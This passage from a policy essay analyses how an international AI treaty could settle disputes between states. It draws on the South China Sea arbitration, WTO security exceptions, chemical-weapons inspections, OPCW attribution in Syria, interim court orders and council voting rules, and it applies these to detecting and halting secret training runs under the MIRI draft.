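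The choice would still attract complaints of bias. China attacked the South China Sea tribunal partly because the ITLOS President who had appointed most of its members was from Japan, which has its own maritime dispute with China. The nationality rule in Annex VII excludes only citizens of the two parties. An AI agreement could reduce the problem by filling empty seats by lot from an agreed list, as some trade agreements do, although the parties would first have to name people to the list.

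### China's absence from the South China Sea case

The Philippines used these rules in January 2013. It challenged China's claim to historic rights within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea on Chinese maps, and complained about Chinese conduct around several reefs. China returned the complaint and appointed no arbitrator. The ITLOS President filled China's seat in March and the remaining three in April, 92 days after the Philippines started the case. The presiding arbitrator soon stepped down over a possible conflict of interest, and the President replaced him in June.

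China never appeared, but in December 2014 it published a position paper. China argued that the case was really about sovereignty over land and about sea boundaries. UNCLOS does not regulate sovereignty over land, and China had filed a declaration in 2006 excluding disputes over sea boundaries, as Article 298 allows. China also argued that the two countries had agreed to settle the matter through negotiation. The tribunal treated the paper as an objection to its jurisdiction and held a separate hearing on it. *Ruling of the Permanent Court of Arbitration on the West Philippine Sea*, a press release posted by Philippine senator Loren Legarda, dates the decision to 29 October 2015. The tribunal accepted jurisdiction over some claims and postponed its decision on others. China had obtained a hearing on its objections without taking part, and the decision came 33 months after the case began.

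Under Article 9 of Annex VII, a party's absence "shall not constitute a bar to the proceedings", but the tribunal must satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law. The Philippines therefore could not win by default. The tribunal hired its own experts on coral reefs and navigation, sent China the documents and invited it to comment. It also turned down part of the Philippine case, including a complaint about a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, which it considered a military matter outside its jurisdiction.

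The five arbitrators issued a unanimous award on 12 July 2016, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016). The Peace Palace Library's *The South China Sea Arbitration* says they found no legal basis for China to claim historic rights to resources within the nine-dash line beyond the rights the convention gives it. They did not decide who owns the islands. China declared the award null and void the same day.

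The safeguards achieved as much as could reasonably be expected. They produced a complete tribunal, a ruling on jurisdiction and a reasoned decision that was legally binding on China. Within two weeks, Australia, Japan and the United States jointly called on both parties to comply with the decision. Without it, they would have had to choose between the Philippine and Chinese readings of the convention.

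But China did not give up its claim or its artificial islands, and UNCLOS has no body to supervise compliance. The case also took almost three and a half years, during which China did most of its island-building. Annex VII normally divides a tribunal's expenses equally between the parties, but China paid nothing, and the Philippines advanced China's share as well as its own. A poorer complainant might have run out of money before the tribunal reached a decision.

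Russia's behaviour in a similar case suggests that a state may reject a tribunal and still make some concessions later. In September 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship. The Netherlands began an Annex VII arbitration on 4 October, as vLex's *The Arctic Sunrise* records, and Russia refused to take part. The tribunal eventually awarded about €5.4 million, and Russia paid €2.7 million in a 2019 settlement. However, Russia could pay that sum without changing any policy it cared about. A government that had to give up a frontier model would be closer to China's position.

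Evidence would also be harder to get in an AI case. Satellites can photograph a new island, and the South China Sea tribunal could compare the pictures with old surveys and Chinese public statements. Satellite pictures would not show what a data centre was computing, and an accused state that stayed away would keep the logs and chip records to itself. The South China Sea case is therefore good evidence that a tribunal can form and rule without the accused state, but little evidence that it could establish that a secret training run took place.

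Petrig leaves open whether the Chinese and Russian absences are isolated or the start of a trend, and warns that non-appearance could undermine the system even when cases continue. This is a reason to make participation attractive, for example by protecting confidential evidence. Letting an absence stop the case would be a poor response, because it would give every accused state an incentive to stay away.

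### National security as a way out

Most governments want some protection for military secrets and decisions, and treaties often provide it through a security exception. How much the exception weakens a treaty depends on what it covers and who decides whether it applies.

UNCLOS allows a state to exclude "disputes concerning military activities" from compulsory procedures by filing a declaration, as China did in 2006. But the tribunal could still decide whether an activity was military. It noted that China had repeatedly described the artificial islands as civilian, and it declined to classify their construction as military when China itself had not.

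That reasoning would help in the example of the undeclared data centre in western China. If China first told the United States that the building ran weather forecasts, a tribunal could hold China to that description when it later claimed a military exception. But other governments would then learn to call their data centres military from the start.

A *self-judging* exception gives even more protection, because the state that invokes it decides whether its conditions are met. The best-known argument over such an exception concerns Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods. The article allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations, which concern nuclear materials, supplies for the military, and wars or other emergencies in international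 relations. The words "which it considers" clearly give the member some discretion, but governments disagreed for decades about whether that discretion covered the whole exception.

In April 2019, a WTO panel ruled in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* on whether panels can review a member's invocation of the security exception in Article XXI. Russia had restricted the movement of Ukrainian goods by road and rail across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked the exception and argued that the panel could not examine the matter further. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that panels could not review such an invocation.

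The panel disagreed. It held that it could decide objectively whether there was a war or other emergency and whether the member had acted during it. An emergency could include armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis. Political or economic disagreements alone would not normally qualify.

The panel gave the member more freedom to decide what its essential security interests were and what was necessary to protect them, but still required it to act in good faith. A member had to describe its security interest well enough to show that it was genuine, and the measure had to be plausibly connected to that interest. The closer the situation was to war, the less the member had to explain.

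Russia won on this test because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine had been in an emergency since 2014 and that the transit restrictions were plausibly connected to that emergency. The panel accepted Russia's security claim but established that such a claim does not automatically end a case. Later panels used the same test to rule against a powerful country. In 2022 they rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no sufficiently grave emergency in international relations. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its national security decisions.

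Copying the GATT wording into an AI agreement would give the accused state a strong defence. A general-purpose model can help write software, plan logistics and find weaknesses in a rival's networks, so almost any large training run has a plausible connection to security. If the United States accused China, Beijing could cite American chip controls and military tension over Taiwan as evidence of an emergency. A tribunal that applied the 2019 test faithfully might accept that defence without finding that the model was below the training threshold.

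Leaving out military activity altogether would be worse. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities protecting national security interests. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These exclusions are tolerable in laws mainly about rights and products, but in a treaty limiting dangerous training they would exempt the projects that rivals feared most.

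Miotti's draft avoids this problem by applying its ban to "civilian or military" development. The training limits proposed by Scher and colleagues have no military exemption either. However, Scher and colleagues concede in their commentary that no agreement can stop a state from taking protective action it considers necessary for its security.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better precedent. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to develop or use chemical weapons, and they cannot defend a nerve agent programme by calling it essential to national security. A government that believes it needs such a programme must withdraw from the treaty openly. Security concerns still affect how inspectors handle unrelated secrets at a site, but not what the treaty forbids.

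Such a strict rule could deter some states from joining an AI agreement. Petrig notes that some states would have found it difficult to join UNCLOS without its exceptions. Negotiators could address part of this concern by protecting military information during a case, but exempting military training runs would defeat most of the treaty's purpose.

### A clause for an AI agreement

The following illustrative clause does not come from any published draft. It borrows the structure of Annex VII but shortens the deadlines to suit AI training. The exact numbers would need testing with people who run data centres and arbitrations.

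1. *Consent.* By joining the agreement, each state accepts binding arbitration of any dispute about what the agreement means or whether a party has obeyed it. No state may exclude this clause by reservation.
2. *Talks.* The accused state must answer a complaint within five days. From the seventh day, the complaining state may begin arbitration alone, whatever the state of the talks.
3. *Appointments.* The complaining state names one of five arbitrators when it begins the case. The accused state has five days to name another, and the two states have the same five days to agree on the other three. The President of the ICJ then fills every empty seat within three days from a standing list. If the President is a national of either state, the next senior judge who is not does so.
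4. *Jurisdiction.* The arbitrators decide any argument about whether they may hear the case. They continue to collect evidence while they consider it.
5. *Absence.* The case continues if a state stays away or refuses to pay. The arbitrators must still be satisfied that the complaint is within their powers and is supported by the facts and the law. A common fund advances an absent state's share of the costs.
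6. *Security.* A state may ask the arbitrators to limit who sees secret information. It may not use national security as a defence for exceeding a training threshold, or as a reason to stop the arbitrators from deciding whether it did so.

In the MIRI draft, this clause would replace the Council's power to decide whether a state had committed a violation. China could no longer veto that finding, and Brazil could bring a complaint against China without Chinese and American support. Gaining access to a data centre or forcing a state to accept a remedy would still depend on the Council's rules, unless the negotiators changed those too.

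The timetable depends on people on the standing list dropping other work at a few days' notice. A permanent court would avoid that difficulty. States have moved eight cases from Annex VII arbitration to ITLOS by agreement, and Petrig suggests that lower costs and greater speed may have been among the reasons. But a permanent AI court would have to attract and pay qualified judges even in years without cases, and governments would have to agree on whom to appoint.

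Under the illustrative clause, the arbitrators could be in place by day 15, compared with about day 90 under Annex VII. If the cluster of ten thousand chips began its run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the day of the complaint, it would also finish around day 15. The arbitrators could still rule on whether the run was legal, but the accused state would already have the model unless somebody had ordered a halt.

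## Establishing the facts and stopping the activity in time

Arbitrators would need evidence from inside the accused state's data centres, so a treaty needs rules for getting inspectors in. It also needs a way to halt suspicious work while the inspectors travel and the arbitrators deliberate.

### When a council cannot agree on an inspection

Treaties that provide for challenge inspections differ most in what happens if the governments on the council disagree. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any party request an inspection of any site in another party's territory. Preparations begin once the Director-General, who heads the convention's staff, has checked that the request is complete. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. They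 must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Because the threshold is a share of all members, abstaining or missing the meeting has the same effect as voting to let the inspection go ahead.

Under the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, at least 30 members of the Executive Council must approve an inspection within 96 hours, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The Council would have 51 members, and again neither side votes. An abstention here therefore counts against the inspection. Once at work, the inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, but they may then continue unless a majority of all Council members votes to end the inspection.

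The MIRI draft requires consensus for an inspection, so a single objection can prevent one, and both sides must approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model and quote the paragraph that gives every party the right to request an inspection. But they do not adopt the convention's voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes against it.

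| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test-ban treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to approve one | Consensus to approve one |
| If the council is divided | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection | No inspection |
| Can the two sides vote? | No | No | Yes, if they are Council members |
| Time for the council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours | No limit |
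| Who chooses the inspectors | Director-General | Director-General | Both sides must approve them |

If two-fifths of a council favoured an inspection, two-fifths opposed it and the rest abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons treaty but not under the other two treaties.

The chemical rule would work even with MIRI's two-member Council, because inspections would go ahead without the members having to agree. If the United States accused China, neither could vote, so nobody could stop the inspection. If the United States accused Brazil, China could vote against the inspection, but one member out of two is less than the three-quarters needed to stop it.

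A state could misuse an automatic right to inspections, for example to look around a competitor's data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this partly by having its Council review, after an inspection, whether the accuser abused the right and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory, which would be a more useful safeguard if inspections were automatic. But an ally of the accused state could then use up the year's quota with pointless requests, so the treaty would have to divide the quota among requesting states.

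By joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States and China both agreed on paper to inspections they could not veto, which partly answers the objection that they would never do so. However, a 1998 American statute lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. By 2022, 25 years after the convention took effect, no government had requested a challenge inspection, so there is no evidence of what a great power would do if inspectors arrived at one of its military sites. Governments may have held back because an accuser could be embarrassed, or worse, if the inspectors found nothing.

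The nuclear rule is equally untested, because the test-ban treaty is not yet in force. According to the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, it will enter into force only 180 days after all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it. The United States and China are on that list and have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

Joint approval of the inspectors would be easier to fix than the voting rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may reject individual inspectors when their names go on a standing list, but not after it learns of an inspection. The MIRI draft already has the Technical Body work with the parties on lists of approved inspectors. Negotiators could make approval final once an inspector is listed, so that a state would have to object before anyone accused it.

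### The power to name the state responsible

Inspectors can sometimes establish what happened at a site but not who was responsible. This problem would be common in AI disputes. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. If that company trained a forbidden model, the third country might blame the other two.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, faced a similar gap in Syria. Its staff could report whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who (UN News, 2018). In 2015 the UN Security Council therefore set up a joint inquiry with the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) records that the inquiry blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015,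 and Syria for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed renewing the inquiry's mandate, which expired in November 2017.

Britain and its allies took the matter to the OPCW's conference of all parties, where no state has a veto. More than 64 countries agreed to hold a special session (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). On 27 June 2018 the conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal needed a two-thirds majority (*Syria chemical attacks*, 2018). Another 26 states abstained, but the conference does not count abstentions, so the proposal passed with 77 per cent. If abstentions had counted, it would have failed with 62 per cent.

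Russia's delegate declared "categorical disagreement" with the decision (Kalamanov, 2018, *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). *Chemical weapons*, a yearbook chapter by McLeish, describes the Russian and Iranian objections. Russia argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that assigning blame is an important part of that power. Iran argued that the convention had never given the OPCW's staff the right to assign blame. Opponents wanted the parties to amend the convention first, while supporters relied on the conference's general powers to promote the convention's purpose and review compliance. The supporters' reading was reasonable, but an AI treaty could avoid this argument by stating from the beginning that inspectors may name the state responsible.

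Opponents then tried to stop the work through the budget. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on a budget that included money for it, with 27 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. Approval required two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so the budget fell one vote short. In November the full conference adopted it by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. The investigation continued because a second body could approve the money. The MIRI draft gives that power only to its Council, where one objection would defeat the budget.

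The OPCW's new team concluded that the Syrian air force was responsible for attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017 and Saraqib in February 2018. On 21 April 2021 the conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights and its eligibility for office in the OPCW. This was the first time the parties had used the convention's provision for sanctions, according to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons.

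The suspension lasted until July 2026, when the Executive Council lifted it by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency. *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the decision as a reward for cooperation by the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in 2024. Inspectors had recently gained access to undeclared sites, and the OPCW had announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. The change of government probably did more to bring about this cooperation than the loss of voting rights did.

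The Syrian case is good evidence that a majority can create an investigation that a great power opposes. Russia, China and India all voted against it. But the accused state was not a great power, and four years passed between the Ltamenah attacks and the suspension. The OPCW also had samples, victims and munitions to work with. A secret training run would leave less evidence, and the accused would hold most of it.

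### Intelligence, trade secrets and refusals

A government may know about a hidden data centre only because it has an informant inside or has broken into the network. It may lose that source if it shows other governments its evidence, but otherwise they have to take its word.

Inspections offer a way around this, because the intelligence only has to justify a search. The inspectors can then collect their own evidence, which the accuser can use without revealing how it first learned about the site. The test-ban treaty lets a state base its request on information from its own satellites and sensors, provided it gathered the information in line with international law. The MIRI draft has a similar condition, but it expressly includes cyber operations among the permitted methods. Governments disagree about when hacking is lawful, so the accused state could argue that the request relied on an illegal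 intrusion. An AI treaty should let it make that argument to the arbitrators later, without delaying the inspection.

If the accuser will not share its intelligence even with the council, neutral experts could examine it in private and report only whether it justifies an inspection. This would be acceptable for that purpose but not for ruling that a state had broken the agreement, because the accused state could not answer evidence it had never seen.

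The MIRI draft has a more serious weakness. It requires the Technical Body to protect state secrets and the identities of whistleblowers, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered and in full. Read literally, the draft would send China an American tip about a data centre in western China before any inspector left for the site. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret run would be in danger even if the Technical Body removed their name, since the details might show who could have known them. The draft does not specify which duty takes priority. It needs an exception that keeps such information from the accused state, at least until inspectors have secured the site and any informant is safe.

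The accused state also has secrets to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets it shield equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the state must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance by other means. The inspectors' final report describes how much access they received and records any refusal to admit an observer from the accusing country.

Inspectors would find it harder to separate the relevant from the irrelevant in a data centre, because the training code, data and model are both commercial secrets and the best evidence. They could begin with less sensitive evidence, such as the number of chips, the network cabling and the electricity bill, but this proves less. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full power, before cooling, whether they are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Inspectors would need logs or monitoring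 devices to tell the difference.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a state uses its chips without exposing its secrets, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. It finds that the methods could eventually back each other up, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely more on people and paperwork.

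If a state refuses to cooperate, a tribunal may be able to draw conclusions from the refusal. The leading case began in 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain could not prove who had laid them, but in 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. The court reasoned that when a state has exclusive control over the place where the evidence is, its accuser may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as that evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

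The same judgment shows how cautious the court can be. When Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, the court would not draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves supported. WTO tribunals have been similarly careful. In a 1999 case about Canadian support for aircraft exports, the WTO's appeal judges confirmed that a panel may draw an unfavourable conclusion when a government withholds information. But they did not fault the panel for declining to do so when Canada withheld details of a financing deal.

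In the example from western China, a tribunal might have records of chip purchases, satellite images of the cooling equipment, and China's refusal to admit inspectors. Together, this evidence could establish that China had an undeclared cluster. It would not show whether the cluster had performed 9 × 10²³ operations, which could be legal with permission, or 1.1 × 10²⁴, which would be illegal even with permission.

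The treaty could state in advance what arbitrators may infer when a state refuses an inspection. If inspectors offer a check that would reveal only the total amount of computation, and the state rejects it without proposing an equally good one, the arbitrators could presume that the total exceeded the treaty's threshold. The state could still disprove this with its own records. An honest government might have sound military reasons for keeping inspectors away from its servers, but it would have much less reason to hide a single number. The presumption would therefore be fair only if a check this narrow was available.

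### A run can be over before the accused state replies

Scher and colleagues put the speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, ten thousand of them would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 253,000 seconds,

or about 2.9 days. The accused state has five days to reply to a complaint, so it could exceed the limit before its answer was due.

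| H100-class chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen chips unmonitored. A single cluster of that size would work so slowly that almost any procedure could finish before it did. A cluster of a thousand chips would also leave time for a reply, an inspection and perhaps a ruling, but one with ten thousand or more would usually finish before the procedure did.

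Further training of an existing model would be faster still. The MIRI draft limits it to 10²³ FLOP, which ten thousand chips could perform in about seven hours. A government could receive a call for an inspection in the morning, finish the run by the evening and open the site the next day, within the draft's 24-hour limit.

Automatic inspections would not solve this problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. The nuclear inspectors would have six days from the request to reach the country. Inspectors on either timetable could arrive after the model had been completed and taken away. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The MIRI draft allows officials to search people and vehicles leaving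 the site once the Council has called for an inspection, but this would not stop someone from sending a copy over the network.

The chips are much harder to hide. Ten thousand H100s normally fill about 1,250 servers, which workers could not remove unnoticed in a few hours. It would therefore help if the treaty made an undeclared cluster a violation in itself, as the MIRI draft does. Inspectors who arrived too late to see the run could still count the servers. The accuser could also complain earlier, since a large data centre takes months to build and needs a power supply that satellites and grid records may reveal.

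This still leaves declared data centres, whose operators can switch from permitted work to a forbidden run with a few commands. The treaty would need continuous monitoring to detect the switch and somebody with the authority to stop the run at once.

### Orders to stop while the case continues

An *interim order* is a binding instruction to stop or preserve something until the dispute is decided. It does not determine who is right. In an AI case, the order might require an operator to halt a training run, keep the logs and leave the chips where they are.

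The MIRI draft lets the Technical Body order a pause in a training run if its monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the Technical Body considers the run safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs. This would be useful at a declared site, where inspectors are already present. But the power depends on monitoring, and the Technical Body cannot monitor a run it does not know about.

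The draft requires a party that discovers an undeclared run above the thresholds to report and halt it. That would work if the Chinese government found a rogue company breaking the rules, but not if the United States accused the Chinese government of hiding the run, because China would deny that there was anything to halt. The draft does not provide for any order that would apply while the two governments disagree about the facts.

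The Director-General can also use the 30-day emergency changes described earlier to adjust the training thresholds, the size of the clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. For instance, the training limit could drop from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP after the Director-General learns of a more efficient training method. This could make an ongoing run illegal, but it would also affect every other developer, so it is poorly suited to dealing with one suspicious data centre.

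The draft does not exempt pauses from the Council members' veto over the Technical Body, so China could cancel one at a Chinese data centre within minutes. Emergency changes to the thresholds may be slightly safer. The draft mentions the veto when it discusses extending them beyond 30 days, so the Director-General could argue that members cannot veto them before then, but a member could reply that its general veto covers every decision. The negotiators could settle both questions by letting a pause stand for a fixed period even if Council members object.

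Legally, a court would be better placed to issue an order against a great power. The ICJ can order interim measures while a case is pending if it finds that it probably has jurisdiction, that the rights claimed are plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. A nearly completed forbidden model would fit the last condition well, because a later ruling could not erase the engineers' knowledge of how to build it or ensure that every copy was found.

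The ICJ can also act quickly. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The court issued an order the next day, without a hearing, but Arizona executed him that same day. In 2001 the court ruled that its interim orders are legally binding, which governments had disputed for decades, and that the United States had violated the LaGrand order.

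Fast, binding court orders have failed to stop states that considered their security at stake. In June 1973 the ICJ told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand, and France resumed testing the following month. In March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine brought its case, the court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, but Russia continued. Two years later, the court concluded that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that the invasion itself had violated the Genocide Convention. Fast interim orders thus also have a disadvantage for the accused state, since a court may restrain it before fully examining the court's own jurisdiction.

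The International Court of Justice would need both states' consent, and arbitrators would not yet be appointed when the complaint arrived. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, either party may ask for interim measures while an arbitration is being set up. If the parties can't agree within two weeks on a court to decide the request, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) decides it. The Netherlands used this rule after Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*. ITLOS took about a month to order the release of the ship and its crew in return for a bond of €3.6 million. Russia rejected the order, but it let the crew go under an amnesty and released the ship in 2014.

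An AI treaty would need to shorten those weeks to hours. A judge from a standing list could be on call at all times, with authority to issue an order within 24 hours of a complaint. If the complaint came when ten thousand chips began their run, an order after one day would stop them at about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third of the limit. The illustrative arbitration clause in the previous section makes the complaining state wait a week before it can begin a case, so the judge would have to be available during that week.

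The judge should normally let the accused state choose between shutting down the suspected chips and keeping them running while inspectors confirm that they are being used for something else. A government that was using them to forecast the weather, for example, could then continue. This would also help with compliance, because an order to stop is of little use if nobody can check whether the chips are off. If the state refused both options, satellites might still detect heat from the site, and the arbitrators could take the refusal into account.

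Wrongly pausing a training run would do much less harm than wrongly letting it continue. Developers regularly save a model's parameters during training and can resume from the last copy. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, ten thousand idle chips cost about $6.7 million over two weeks, and a common fund could compensate the owner if the complaint proved unfounded. The lost time might matter more than the money, especially to a company racing a foreign competitor, and a rival government might exploit this by filing one complaint after another. The judge should therefore require some evidence before issuing an order, and refuse a second one based on the same facts. The order should expire a few days after the arbitrators take office unless they renew it.

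## Voting rules when a political council decides the dispute

An interim order could delay a suspicious training run for a few days, but somebody must still decide whether the accused state broke the agreement. The MIRI draft and the earlier book draft both give that decision to a council of governments, so the outcome depends heavily on how many votes a finding requires and whose votes count.

### One accusation under different rules

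Suppose a council has seven members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India and Japan. The United States accuses China of exceeding the training limit, and inspectors report that it did. Russia sides with China. The other four governments accept the report, so five members favour a finding of violation and two oppose it.

The MIRI draft uses *positive consensus*, so China can block the finding by objecting. Disqualifying China would take away its vote, but Russia could still object.

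An *individual veto* gives only certain members the power to block a decision. If a simple majority decides but the United States and China each hold a veto, China can again stop the finding. This time, disqualifying China would let the finding pass, because Russia has no veto and loses by five votes to one. If Russia also had a veto, it could block the finding on China's behalf.

A *qualified majority* is a voting threshold above one half, often two-thirds. If a decision needs *k* votes out of *n*, opponents can block it with *n* − *k* + 1 votes. On a seven-member council, a two-thirds majority is five votes, so three members can block a decision. China and Russia would need one more government to vote with them to do so.

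The effect of disqualification then depends on how the treaty counts the two-thirds. If it counts only members entitled to vote, removing China leaves six voters and lowers the requirement to four, so Russia would need two partners to block the finding. If it counts all seven members, the finding still needs five votes, and China's missing vote has the same effect as a vote against. Disqualifying the United States as well, which might seem fair, would then let Russia block the finding alone, because only four other members could vote for it. The Executive Council of the Chemical Weapons Convention normally needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, so negotiators who copied that rule and then barred both sides from voting would create this problem by accident.

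*Weighted voting* gives some members more votes than others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes distributing votes by investment in a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), with the United States holding 52 per cent. If a simple majority settled complaints, the United States could clear itself of any accusation. The founders would be a small group of democratic countries, so the proposal is not designed to judge accusations between the United States and China.

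The model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that Intelsat gave governments votes according to their use of the system. Its interim agreement of 1964 gave the American member about 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. The United States could therefore block those decisions but not make them alone.

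Suppose that in the seven-member council the United States has 40 votes, China has 30, and the other five members, including Russia, have 6 each. If a finding against China needs two-thirds of the 100 votes and only Russia sides with China, it fails with 64 votes in favor and 36 against. If China is disqualified from voting, the finding passes easily, but the United States then holds 40 of the remaining 70 votes and could convict China on its own under a simple majority rule.

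Under *negative consensus*, a decision passes unless every member objects. The inspectors' report would stand because five members support it, and it would still stand if only the United States did. The council should therefore vote on an independent report and never on the accusation itself. If it voted on the accusation, any accuser could convict anyone with its own vote. Disqualifying the accused member from voting is unhelpful under this rule. If the inspectors had cleared China, China's vote would guarantee that their report stood, but without that vote the other members could reject it unanimously.

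The table lists who could stop the finding, assuming the other governments do not change their positions unless stated.

| Rule | All seven vote | China disqualified | China and the United States disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive consensus | China or Russia | Russia | Russia |
| Majority, with vetoes for the United States and China | China | Nobody | Nobody |
| Two-thirds of eligible voters | China and Russia with one more | Russia with two more | Russia with one more |
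| Two-thirds of all members | China and Russia with one more | Russia with one more | Russia |
| Two-thirds of weighted votes still eligible | China and Russia together | Russia with three small members | Russia with one more |
| Negative consensus on the inspectors' report | Nobody, while one member supports it | Nobody, while one voter supports it | Nobody, while one voter supports it |

### Disqualification with and without an ally

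The League of Nations combined consensus with disqualification in 1925, when Britain and Turkey disputed whether the province of Mosul belonged to Turkey or to Iraq, which Britain then administered. The League's Council had to decide unanimously. It asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether the two sides' votes counted. The court advised that both could vote but neither could prevent unanimity, because nobody may be judge in his own suit. The Council awarded nearly all of the province to Iraq in December, and Turkey accepted the border in a treaty six months later. This worked because no other Council member was willing to block the decision on Turkey's behalf.

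A government could cite the Mosul opinion to argue that parties to a dispute are disqualified from voting on it even when the treaty, like the MIRI draft, does not say so. But if a council has only two members, disqualifying the accused would let the accuser decide alone, and disqualifying both would leave no one to decide.

If the council deadlocks over an inspection, a default outcome can settle the matter, which is why the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would work with two members. A default cannot settle whether a state has violated the agreement, because presuming guilt would make every accusation succeed in a deadlock, while presuming innocence would in effect give the accused state a veto.

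### The record of two-party commissions

The United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly used two-party bodies for arms control, and the record of those bodies is the closest available test of a Council made up of the United States and China. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited both countries' missile defences, created a Standing Consultative Commission. Delegations from both governments met there in private, normally at least twice a year, to discuss doubts about compliance.

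The commission handled some technical questions well. In 1975 the United States complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be using an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles during tests, which the treaty prohibited. The activity stopped soon afterwards, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a clearer definition of such tests. The privacy of the talks made it easier for the Soviet Union to change its behaviour without admitting anything.

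In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because one deep inland could help to direct a missile defence. The United States raised the radar in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission and publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation. The Soviet Union replied that the radar would track satellites, which the treaty permitted, and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. The commission could not make a finding without Soviet agreement.

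The Soviet Union stopped building the radar in 1987. In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted to his country's parliament that it had violated the treaty. The dispute ended after six years because the Soviet Union by then had a leadership that wanted arms reductions, and the United States had refused to conclude new strategic arms treaties while the radar stood. The radar was still there after six years of argument, but the cluster of ten thousand chips described earlier could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in three days.

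Later commissions also decided by consensus. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international security arrangements for lessons about AI. They report that Washington and Moscow resolved disputes under the 1991 START treaty, which reduced their nuclear arsenals, through diplomacy and the treaty's joint commission. The commission under its successor, New START, stopped meeting after October 2021. In January 2023, the United States formally accused Russia of violating New START, partly because Russia would not attend the commission. The commission could not rule on Russia's absence because it could not act without Russia. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the following month, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

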